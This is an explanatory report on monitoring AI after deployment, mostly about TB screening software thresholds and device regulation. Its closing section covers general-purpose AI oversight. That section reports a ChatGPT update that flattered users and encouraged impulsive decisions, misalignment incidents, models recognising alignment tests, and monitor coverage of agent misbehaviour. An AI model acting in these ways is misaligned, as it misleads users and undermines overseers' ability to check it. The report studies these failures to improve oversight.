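| Counted as healthy | Left out | 0.87% |
| Status imputed | Status imputed | 1.1% |
| Counted as healthy | Status imputed | 0.89% |
| Latent class model | Latent class model | 1.2% |

Imputing means filling in missing results with plausible ones. A statistical model, fitted to data from the tested people, estimates how sputum results relate to age, sex, symptoms, X-ray readings and CAD scores. It then generates a result for each untested person 80 times, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain they are. When the team imputed results for everyone, the number of additional cases averaged 41 but ranged from 15 to 222.

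A latent class model treats true TB status as unknown even for people with sputum results, because sputum tests are sometimes wrong too. It estimates who has TB from the pattern of results across symptoms, X-ray readings, CAD scores and laboratory tests.

The team's best estimate of prevalence was 0.97%. Leaving out all the untested people gave a figure almost three times as high, because those who remained had symptoms or suspicious X-rays. The other five methods came reasonably close.

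When all untested people were counted as healthy, a threshold of 13 detected 128 of the 142 cases (90.1%), with a specificity of 74.2%. At that threshold, about 26% of people would be sent for sputum tests. Imputing results only for the eligible people gave almost the same sensitivity, 89.7%. Vanobberghen and colleagues conclude that other countries can use the simple method of counting untested people as healthy, provided that a similar share of eligible people went untested.

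The agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks because the first three methods in the table use the same 142 cases, so they must give the same sensitivity at any threshold. Imputing results for the eligible people added only nine cases on average. The assumption that people without symptoms or a suspicious X-ray are healthy matters more.

A study of South African data, *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, estimates that 15.3% of people with TB could be in this untested group (range 5.0% to 36.4%). If the share were the same in Lesotho and all of these people scored below 13, the real sensitivity would be about 76%. The true figure is probably higher, because Lesotho's survey staff had instructions to call an X-ray suspicious if in doubt, and they did so for 28% of people.

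A survey is therefore a cheap way to choose a first threshold, and its images are a useful reference set for checking software updates. But most countries can't repeat a national survey whenever their equipment or population changes.

### Adjusting the threshold while screening goes on

The Stop TB Partnership's 2021 practical guide, *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, lists four strategies for setting a threshold. They range from a full research study, like the toolkit's, to "set and forget", with "reactive adjustment" and iterative threshold score calibration in between. In iterative calibration, a programme starts screening with a provisional threshold and uses the results to improve it in rounds until the programme meets its targets. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023) reports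 that this method was still in pilot testing in 2023.

The Manila project shows how a programme can adjust its threshold in rounds. To set the first threshold, the team ran CAD4TB on 641 X-rays from its earlier screening, in which radiologists had referred 224 people. The 224th highest score was 27, and the team set the threshold slightly lower, at 25, to be safe. The laboratory could handle 30 CAD referrals a day and the mobile unit screened up to 87 people a day, so the team calculated that the software could refer at most about 35% of them.

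After two weeks the referral rate was 37.5% among only 88 people, and the team raised the threshold to 28. In a sample that small, a true rate of 35% can easily appear as anything from 25% to 45%. Later results suggest the decision was right, because even at 28 the software referred 32.6% of nearly 8,000 people.

Eight months later, the team looked at test results by score. Of 473 people who scored between 28 and 31 and gave sputum, only seven had TB. The team therefore raised the threshold to 32.

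Confirmed cases then fell from 4.9% to 4.2% of people screened, and the results by score also help to explain this fall. People who scored between 28 and 31 had made up only 2% of the cases, so the higher threshold should have reduced the figure by about 0.1 percentage points. The remaining 0.6 points could be due to chance, fewer ill people attending, or the AI detecting fewer of them.

Adjusting a threshold to keep referrals steady can also hide a decline. Suppose a new X-ray machine makes early TB harder to see and slightly raises the scores of healthy people. The team sees too many referrals and raises the threshold to return the flag rate to its target. The programme now misses cases because of both the machine and the higher threshold. Staff should look for a cause, such as a new machine or software version, before they correct an unexpected change in the flag rate.

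### What each routine figure can reveal

The Stop TB Partnership's guide proposes indicators for monitoring CAD. The Manila project tracked several such indicators, including referrals, sputum collection and positive tests. The table shows which problems they could reveal.

| Figure | Could reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Scores that shift for everyone, as after an update or a new machine | A fall in sensitivity alone, because ill people are so few |
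| Share of flagged people who test positive | A surge in false alarms | Lost cases, since the share can rise when the AI flags only obvious disease |
| Confirmed cases per person screened | A large fall in sensitivity, if the disease stays equally common | A small fall, or one that coincides with a rise in disease |
| Share who test positive just above the threshold | Scores that have moved down | Ill people who now get very low scores |
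| Cases among cleared people with symptoms | Misses in people who feel ill | Misses in people without symptoms |
| Share of flagged people who give sputum | Problems at the screening site that reduce the case count | Any change in the AI |

The share of people scoring just above the threshold who test positive can help to distinguish a worse AI from a rarer disease. In Manila, 3.5% of people who scored between 32 and 35 tested positive, compared with about 18% of those who scored in the 50s. If an update lowered every score by 20 points, the people who now scored 32 to 35 would be those who used to score 52 to 55, so the share testing positive in that range would rise to roughly 18%. The flag rate would fall by more than half, and the programme would miss about one in seven of the cases it had been finding. If the disease had become rarer instead, the share testing positive just above the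 threshold would fall.

This check needs no extra sputum tests, only a record of each person's score alongside their test result. It fails if the AI stops recognising some kind of damage altogether, because people with that damage then score far below the threshold.

Programmes that already test people with symptoms whom the AI has cleared, as Manila's did, can also learn from those results without extra testing. HIV clinics can provide more results. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which two of three products had a sensitivity about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV, and they argue that a negative CAD result should never delay a test that such a patient needs. A clinic that follows this advice will test some people whom the AI has cleared, and can count how many have TB. The count covers only patients with HIV, but a sudden rise would be a good reason to investigate.

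Every figure based on confirmed cases also depends on the laboratory. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people who lived with TB patients, in which the routine single sputum test found only 7 of the 23 who had TB at the start. If a laboratory started losing or spoiling samples, the programme would find fewer cases even though the AI worked as well as before.

### What the first users say

Creswell and colleagues gathered the experience of people who run or support CAD programmes in several countries, including staff of the Stop TB Partnership. They considered full calibration studies generally impractical because these cost too much, delay use of the software and need repeating whenever the population or software version changes. Users particularly valued being able to raise the threshold when the laboratory was busy and lower it when it had spare capacity.

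Many experienced users had set their thresholds by having a radiologist read the same X-rays as the software for a short time and taking sputum from anyone either one flagged. If nobody flagged only by the radiologist has TB, the software is catching at least as many cases as the radiologist. A programme could sensibly repeat this check for a few weeks after each update. But it needs a radiologist, and the Nigerian state of Adamawa had two in its public sector for 4.5 million people. It also can't find cases that both miss. A change in how often the two disagree may also come from the people. In a Vietnamese project cited by Chen and colleagues, agreement between CAD and human readers changed over time alongside training and other changes to the programme.

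Internet access affects who controls updates. Most suppliers prefer to run their software on central servers, which are cheaper, easier to repair and easier to upgrade. Central servers require a good internet connection, which remote parts of Nigeria and prisons in Peru often lack. A screening campaign can use more than 5 gigabytes of data. Pakistan has nevertheless carried out more than 2 million screens with networked mobile units.

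The alternative is to run the software on a local computer. These computers are expensive, and a queue can build up if staff take X-rays too quickly. Both arrangements can complicate monitoring. A central server can give every site a new version overnight, before anyone has tested it. Local computers may keep the old version until somebody visits, leaving a programme with several versions at once and scores to collect from each machine. Some products also have a default threshold that a programme can change only with the supplier's help, which could delay a correction.

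Staff in Manila grew more confident in the software as they saw the project's data and learned that they could adjust the threshold. Some still wanted to test people the software had cleared if their X-rays looked suspicious, and radiologists could overrule it. One staff member argued that missing a few people with mild symptoms was acceptable because those with TB would get worse and come back. Some do, but the project served a very mobile population, and people who have moved away may seek care late or elsewhere.

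### What a programme with 30 tests a day can afford

The Manila project shows how the advice can exceed a programme's means. It originally had a limit of 30 CAD referrals a day, screened people about three days a week and confirmed TB in 4.3% of them. To find 139 people with TB by testing everyone, it would need about 3,200 tests, which would use the whole referral allowance for about 36 weeks. At a prevalence of 1%, it would take about three years, and the supplier might well have released another version by then.

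Chen and colleagues propose a minimum package for programmes with few resources. It consists of a log of software versions, monitoring of referral numbers, occasional sputum tests on a random sample of people, and rules agreed in advance for when to raise the alarm. The log and the referral numbers cost almost nothing and would reveal most problems caused by an update or a new machine. Only the sputum tests on a random sample can find cases the AI has missed in people without symptoms.

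The Manila project could detect a collapse in the AI's accuracy, but not a modest decline, by reserving 5 of its 30 daily tests for randomly chosen people whom the AI had cleared. These 780 tests a year would find about 6 people with TB if the AI caught 90% of cases and about 11 if it caught 80%, a difference too small to rule out chance. If the AI caught only 50%, they would find about 28, and the problem would be obvious within months.

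The sample would also lead to missed diagnoses. To free up the tests, the project would have to raise its threshold and stop testing some people who score just above the current one. In Manila, between 1.5% and 3.5% of such people had TB, so 780 tests on them would have found between 12 and 27 cases. The project would give up a net 6 to 21 diagnoses a year to learn whether its AI still works. A manager with a queue of patients could reasonably hesitate, even though an undetected collapse in the AI's performance would lead to far more missed diagnoses.

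Pooling could avoid most of these tests. The laboratory mixes sputum from several people, tests the mixture once, and tests the individual samples only if the mixture is positive. This works best where TB is rare, as it is among people the AI has cleared. Testing the 780 people in groups of four would take about 220 tests. The project would then lose between three and eight diagnoses above the threshold and gain about six below it.

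In *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB*, WHO now recommends pooling sputum samples to save money and using tongue swabs, which are easier to collect than sputum. Swabs could be especially useful for cleared people, many of whom have no cough and can't easily produce sputum. Pooling dilutes the bacteria and may hide early disease, so a programme should use the same kind of sample and the same pool size each year to compare results.

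## What regulators and professional bodies require, and what is done

A TB project with 30 tests a day has to decide for itself how many to use for checking its AI. Hospitals in richer countries largely have to decide for themselves too, because device law there places most post-sale duties on the manufacturer. Those duties are mainly to handle complaints, report serious events and document changes. None of the four jurisdictions below has a general rule requiring someone to test a sample of the people the AI clears.

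| | Who has to act | On what data | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer | Complaints and other feedback | No fixed interval for measuring accuracy | Manufacturer, and the regulator through inspections and incident reports |
| European Union | Manufacturer | Performance and safety in use | A summary every one or two years | The organisation that certified the product, and authorities on request |
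| United Kingdom | Manufacturer by law, hospital by professional guidance | The supplier's surveillance and local audits | The hospital decides how often to audit | Regulator and the hospital's clinical director |
| India | Manufacturer or importer | Serious adverse events | Within 15 days of learning of one | Licensing authority |

### American plans for future updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires device makers to collect feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* explains. A company can meet these requirements without measuring its AI's sensitivity in live use.

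A manufacturer that expects to keep changing its AI can ask the FDA to approve the changes in advance, using the procedure in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In its application to sell the product, the company lists the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release these changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the plan should cover monitoring in real use, including how often the company will check the AI, what triggers action and how it can return to an earlier version.

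How well such a plan protects patients depends on the test an update must pass. In KwaZulu-Natal, for example, the update to version 7 of CAD4TB slightly raised its AUROC but sharply lowered its sensitivity at an unchanged threshold. A plan that required only an equal or better AUROC would have allowed that update.

The FDA has also proposed monitoring for AI devices in general, in its non-binding draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). Its central advice is that "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the draft a priority for the following 12 months. The work may have been slowed by staff cuts,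 which affected the agency's AI experts, according to MedTech Dive (2026), though some employees got their jobs back.

In the autumn of 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public which measures they use to assess AI in practice, where their data come from, how they divide the work between experts and automatic checks, and what makes them investigate (*Request For Public Comment*, 2025). The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. It stressed that the request was neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules, so American manufacturers have no official answer yet on how many cleared patients to check.

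### European, British and Indian rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a product's performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Screening AI usually falls into risk class IIa or IIb. The manufacturer must summarise this data at least every two years for class IIa and every year for class IIb. The organisation that certified the product can see the summary, and national authorities can ask for it, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it, so a screening programme may never learn what its supplier found.

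The EU's AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor high-risk AI in line with its instructions, warn the supplier of risks and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Six months is too short for breast screening, because an interval cancer can appear up to three years after the mammogram. A hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might be unable to find out what score the AI had given.

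British law makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products after sale, and regulations made in 2024 strengthened that duty. Hospitals have a smaller legal duty, in force since October 2024, to keep a list of any software that helps interpret X-rays or other images made with ionising radiation.

India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 require licensed manufacturers and importers to report suspected, unexpected serious adverse events within 15 days. The Materiovigilance Programme of India also collects reports from hospitals. The quarterly regrading of Google's ARDA system in Tamil Nadu went well beyond what these rules require. Countries with weaker device regulators can rely partly on WHO prequalification, which also focuses on the manufacturer.

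### The Royal College's advice to hospitals

The most detailed advice for hospitals comes from the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists. Its guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), covers radiology and cancer departments in the NHS. In outline, each department should:

1. Name a person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.
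2. List its AI products, with the current version of each and the year it was installed.
3. Regularly compare the AI's results with a reference standard, ideally laboratory results or what eventually happened to the patient, and otherwise the radiologist's report or later images.
4. Track how often the AI and staff disagree, and watch for changes in patients, scanners and image processing.
5. Report incidents through the hospital's own system and to the national regulator's Yellow Card scheme, without depending on the supplier to do it.
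6. Tell the college about new products, so that it can add them to a national registry, and share audit findings with other hospitals.

The registry helps a hospital that suspects a fault find other hospitals with the same product. Taking part is voluntary. The college also gives departments questions to ask their suppliers, such as how they look for drift and whether they retest the AI after an update.

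The list of products needs more detail than the law requires. The year of installation is too vague to link a jump in the flag rate to an update, so a department should record the exact date. It should also record each X-ray machine's software version, because that is what changed in Scotland. Retinal and cervical photographs fall outside the legal duty because they involve no ionising radiation, but the college suggests also listing AI used on other kinds of image.

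Departments decide for themselves how often to audit, how many cases to include and what result should cause alarm. The college gives an example for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. If the AI and the radiologists disagree on 3% of these cases in one audit and 8% in the next, the department might review the cases and monitor more closely. By the usual sample-size formula, each audit needs about 250 cases to detect such a rise reliably.

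Screening programmes should calculate the AI's rate of disagreement with the reference test or human reader separately among people whom that test or reader found to be ill. A rate calculated across everyone screened would be much less useful. If 1% of people have the disease and the AI goes from catching 90% of cases to catching none, that overall rate rises by at most 0.9 percentage points.

### Two audits, one of which can find missed cases

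The college describes a simple audit and an in-depth one. In the simple audit, a radiologist reviews every X-ray that the AI flagged and works out how often the flag was right, which is the positive predictive value. This audit can't find cases the AI missed. A department that did only this audit could see this value rise while sensitivity fell, as would have happened with the CAD4TB update.

For the in-depth audit, language software searches all the radiologists' reports for mentions of the disease and compares them with the AI's results. Experts then settle the disagreements. The audit finds cases that the AI missed but a radiologist reported. The college recommends running the AI silently first, which also lets the department count cases that only the AI found.

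The in-depth audit depends on a radiologist reading every image. In a TB programme where software has replaced the radiologist, there is no report to compare with. Even where there is one, the audit counts a case that both the AI and the radiologist missed as a correct negative. Such shared mistakes made the AI in Thailand's eye-screening study look more sensitive than it was. A department could also have a second radiologist read a small random sample of the X-rays that both the AI and the first radiologist had cleared.

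The guidance describes an audit done after an update to software that measures lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer). The audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The number of nodules detected differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

The other example is the Scottish mammography study, which the college describes inaccurately. De Vries and colleagues ran the AI on stored mammograms and found that recalls had tripled after the machine's upgrade. The college says the AI was in use and the clinical team noticed the increase, but the AI had played no part in clinical decisions and no clinic noticed the change. The lesson about recalibration still holds, but the study is not evidence that ordinary vigilance would catch such a problem.

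### Why incident reports miss a gradual decline

When a server crashes or the AI attaches one patient's result to another's X-ray, staff can see what went wrong and which product caused it. They can also easily notice odd outputs, such as a lung finding on an X-ray of a hand. But when the AI misses a case of TB, its output looks the same as a correct negative result.

Under the college's definition, an event that affects someone's diagnosis is an adverse incident, so a missed case qualifies. But it is reported only if a doctor later diagnoses the disease and someone then connects it with the earlier screening, looks up the old image, decides that the AI should have flagged it and fills in the form. A busy clinic could fail at any of these steps.

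The guidance includes an illustrative case in which this worked. An AI that moved urgent head scans to the top of the reading list was not designed for children, and it failed to move up the scan of a child with bleeding in the skull, which went unread for several hours. A radiologist found the scan later in the same shift, and the department changed its system. The radiologist was going to read every scan, whatever order the AI put them in. If the AI had decided which scans a radiologist would see at all, the mistake might have gone unnoticed until the child got worse.

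A single missed case is also weak evidence that an AI has declined, because an AI with a sensitivity of 90% misses one case in ten when it is working normally. Suppose a service screens 10,000 people a year, 100 of whom have the disease, and the sensitivity falls to 80%. The AI now misses 20 cases a year instead of 10. If doctors report one miss in ten, the service files two reports a year instead of one, which is too small a difference to draw any conclusion from.

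Pooling reports also helps. Across 300 such services, reports would rise from about 300 a year to 600, which a supplier or regulator should notice. But to interpret the rise, they would need to know how many people each software version had screened and whether doctors had become more willing to report. The college sensibly advises hospitals to ask whether their supplier combines incidents from all its customers and tells them what it finds.

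According to RAPS, the American Hospital Association complains that the official US reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It wants the FDA to add details on risks specific to AI. Better categories would help analysts sort the reports they receive, but they wouldn't help doctors discover that a patient they had sent home had cancer.

### How much monitoring takes place

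Published evidence of monitoring in live care is scarce. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, screened 13,329 publications and found 39 that described a method in enough detail to include. Only nine reported testing or using the method in live care. A third of the 39 were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The team contacted authors about details missing from four papers and received one reply.

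Most publications in the review proposed familiar measures, with accuracy figures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values appearing in 27 and the AUROC in 11. Three proposed checking accuracy separately for different groups of patients, and only one had put such a check into practice. Most of these measures require the true diagnosis, which a screening programme lacks for the people its AI clears. The review found one official guideline, which seemed to assume that hospitals could easily get the true diagnosis.

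For an AI that predicts death within 30 days, researchers suggested tracking deaths within five days to get an earlier signal of declining performance. A breast-screening programme could similarly count interval cancers in the first year instead of waiting all three years, although it would have fewer cancers to count.

The review's searches ended in November 2023, so it leaves out newer work such as the ARDA surveillance. It also counts publications rather than hospitals, so a hospital that audits its AI every month without publishing the results is missing from it, as is one that has never checked. The nine publications show how little tested knowledge hospitals can draw on, but they can't be used to estimate the share of hospitals that monitor their AI.

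Comments from the profession suggest that many American practices do little to check their AI tools. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, expects that most practices, especially small ones, will rely on manufacturers' assurances. It bases this on feedback from members rather than a count. The FDA noted in its request for comment that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed test sets, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change.

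### Who should measure, and who should pay

A dispute in 2025 and 2026 concerned how far monitoring after sale could replace review beforehand. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let manufacturers that already had a product on the market sell certain new ones without prior review, provided they monitored their product's performance in use. In its account, *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that it never wanted weaker safeguards and that American patients suffer because new tools arrive slowly.

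The FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) requirements on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limitations of monitoring after a sale among the agency's reasons. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency objected that manufacturers would judge their own risks and write their own plans, and that it would have no means of evaluating them. The agency had also found problems in the performance testing behind every application of one type over several years, including many from companies with an approved product.

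The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice any change that made the software less safe. The FDA replied that a patient's true disease state may not be known until after the AI has contributed to a misdiagnosis. This objection is strong because verification is only partial, so a company can monitor diligently and still learn nothing about missed cases.

Device makers nevertheless want monitoring to stay within their existing quality systems. Two trade associations and the endoscope maker Olympus told the FDA that these systems already cover feedback, complaints and improvement, so separate AI rules would duplicate work. Their best argument is that the manufacturer receives information from every customer, understands the software and can repair it. But the device logs and complaints that Olympus mentions rarely show which patients were ill. The Health Innovation Alliance,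 which also favours the existing framework, accepts compulsory studies for high-risk devices, and such studies could fill that gap.

Hospitals are better placed to find out who was ill because they hold the images and later diagnoses. They also know when a scanner changed or a clinic started to serve different patients. The American College of Radiology objects mainly over money, since American providers get no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, and a small practice can't afford the staff that a university hospital has. If regulators give hospitals this work without funding, many will probably choose the cheapest method, which is to review the cases the AI flagged.

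The college would prefer an independent national registry. If the FDA had granted the petition, the college would have wanted manufacturers to make their products compatible with such a registry and sell only to sites that agreed to send it data. The registry could then compare each site with the rest of the country and report results by patient group and type of equipment. The college runs such a registry, Assess-AI, and cites it as an example, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument for independence is still sound, because a supplier has little reason to look hard for cases its own product missed.

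However, if sites send a registry only the AI's results and the radiologists' reports, the registry will count cases that both missed as healthy, just as a local audit does. Someone still has to pay for reference tests on people who would otherwise get no further testing.

Organising those tests nationally is far cheaper, because 300 sites can share the about 4,400 random tests needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% at a prevalence of 1%. If each test costs $50 with staff time, and each site screens 1,000 people a week, an annual check would cost $220,000, or about 1.4 cents per person screened. A programme could write a charge of that size into its supplier contract and keep control of the sample and the results itself.

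Hospitals would still need a separate chart for each machine to catch local faults caused by, say, a new camera at one clinic. A national screening programme like England's could arrange both levels of monitoring fairly easily, since it already sets common rules and collects results from its sites. In the United States, a registry would first have to get thousands of separate practices to test patients whom their software had cleared.

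## Lessons for the oversight of general-purpose AI

Companies that run chatbots don't have to collect results from thousands of separate practices, because every request passes through their own systems or a partner's. But they still don't know which answers were wrong, because most users never report a bad answer and many can't recognise one. The same problem exists for AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running a program.

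In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each published an account of a decline that its own checks had failed to stop.

### Three faults that made Claude's answers worse

Claude runs on three kinds of computer chip, and customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In early August 2025, some users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that these complaints at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. They became more frequent late in the month, and the company investigated and found three separate faults:

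- From 5 August, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer texts.
- A wrong setting on some servers put odd characters or broken code into the answers.
- A fault in the software that prepares Claude for one kind of chip made the system choose worse wording more often than it should have.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had applied remedies for all three faults by 12 September, 38 days after the first began.

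Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company had also relied too heavily on tests whose results varied by chance, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. The Decoder adds that symptoms differed between platforms and models, which made the causes hard to find.

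An average across all servers would have hidden most of the decline. Suppose Claude normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% on faulty servers. The table uses the same sample-size formula as for a fall in sensitivity.

| Share of test questions that reach faulty servers | Fall in the overall score | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.08 points | about 870,000 |
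| 16% | 1.6 points | about 2,300 |
| 100% | 10 points | 69 |

Testing each group of servers separately is far more efficient than testing them together, for the same reason that a screening programme needs a separate chart for each X-ray machine.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

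The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although its written rules for its models have a section against flattery, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

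OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. User approval was a poor check on this update because flattery could raise approval ratings, much as the CAD4TB update in KwaZulu-Natal would have improved the routine figures.

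The failures that caused most alarm in 2026 were misalignment incidents, in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, rather than declines in performance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) refers to a wave of these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

### Fixed versions and a way back

Developers who build products on these models can often choose a dated version and keep it until the supplier retires it. People who use ChatGPT itself usually get whatever version OpenAI is running that day. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. It admits that its release notes gave too little detail and has since promised to announce even subtle updates. Announcing updates takes little effort and lets users link a change in the answers to a date.

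Keeping the same version gives less protection with a chatbot than with screening software. Claude's faults arose in the systems that run the model, so a customer who had kept the same version could still have got worse answers. A frozen chatbot also keeps its security weaknesses. People constantly look for ways around a chatbot's safeguards, a problem TB screening software does not face, and the company may need to close a gap within hours.

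Preparing in advance to return to an earlier version also works well for general-purpose AI. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that its update was causing problems. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version. The full return took about 24 hours. It would have been much harder if the company could no longer run the old model.

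Returning to an earlier version of a model can't undo the effects of advice people have already followed or restore files an agent has already deleted. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to release agents in stages, starting with tasks whose effects they can reverse.

### Re-running a reference set

Re-running the same questions on each new version is easy, and AI companies already do it on a large scale. OpenAI's April update passed such tests because none of them measured flattery, and the company added tests for it after the update had failed. A TB programme knows in advance that its software can fail in two ways, by missing disease or raising a false alarm. A chatbot has no single task, so its developer has to guess which of its many possible failures to test for.

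A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, because it partly chooses its words at random. A company has to ask each question several times to separate a real change from chance, whereas screening software normally gives a stored image the same score every time.

Many questions people ask a general-purpose AI have no agreed correct answer, whereas a program passes or fails its tests and a sputum test is positive or negative. For example, two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a reply to someone who wants to leave their job was encouraging or reckless. Written rules and a panel for disputed cases would help, as they do in eye screening, but the judgement would still depend on who wrote the rules.

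Developers can also train a model to do well on known tests without making it better in use. Cotra makes this point about tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In screening, the remedy is to keep the test images from the supplier, and an outside body could likewise keep its questions secret. A test can also mislead if the model recognises it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

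Testing AI agents just before release can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught an incident that year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before selling them, and some of the worst damage could happen during that period.

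### Reviewing what raised no alarm

Monitoring AI agents is the closest parallel to partial verification. According to AISI, companies typically have one AI review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. If people check only the tasks the monitor flags, they can't tell how much it misses.

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, the monitor flags 500 and reviewers confirm serious misbehaviour in 50. These figures don't show whether the monitor caught 50 cases out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. If reviewers also read a random 10,000 of the unflagged tasks, they would probably find no cases if the total was 60 and about 50 if it was 5,000. This is the same method as regrading a random sample of cleared retinal photographs. In this example, it would expose a very poor monitor within a day.

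Chatbot answers are harder to judge. A random sample of 400 Sonnet 4 requests would have included about three affected by the routing fault when it began and about 64 in the worst hour. But an affected answer might have looked like an ordinary weak one. Reviewers could compare each sampled answer with a fresh answer to the same request from a server known to be working, without knowing which was which.

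Random review also raises a privacy problem. Hospitals can remove the name from a retinal photograph, but a conversation about someone's marriage may contain identifying details throughout. Companies could ask users for permission to review their conversations, but then the sample would no longer be random. Another AI could read the conversations, though it might miss the same problems as the AI under review.

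### Silent running and local thresholds

In a silent run, OpenAI would send copies of real requests to the new version, hide its answers from users, and have experts compare them with the old version's. It could also track simple measures, such as how often each version agrees with the user. A sudden rise in agreement would be a reason to investigate, like the excess recalls that the London mammography team found in two weeks. OpenAI's small user trial before the April update was not a silent run, because people saw the new answers and their reactions counted in the update's favour.

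Running a hidden version of a model alongside the live one works best for single answers. A person's second message depends on the live version's first reply, so the hidden version can't continue the same conversation. An agent that sends emails or changes files would need a copy of its surroundings in which its actions have no real effect, and other people wouldn't respond to it there.

Users also adapt to a chatbot in ways that a silent run can't capture, whereas the lungs of a person with TB don't change in response to the software's last result. Users learn which instructions work with one version, and these may fail with the next. They also start using the chatbot for different things. OpenAI noted in 2025 that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

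A chatbot has no single score on which to set a threshold. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges a related problem, that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. But letting people choose a personality differs from recalibration, because someone who likes flattery could choose more of it.

Local thresholds suit monitors that watch AI agents, since a monitor can score how suspicious each action looks. A bank whose agents move money could send more actions to human reviewers than a publisher whose agents correct spelling. Each would need its own confirmed cases to choose a threshold, because the same score could mean different things in the two businesses, as the same CAD4TB score did in Dhaka and southern Africa.

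### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies let outsiders examine their work more closely in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

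Anthropic can still remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing.

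Outside readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't fully check its reasons. A British parliamentary committee asked for the complete report, and Anthropic declined. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the committee's chair dated 4 December, asks for a confidential copy by 11 December.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

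On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

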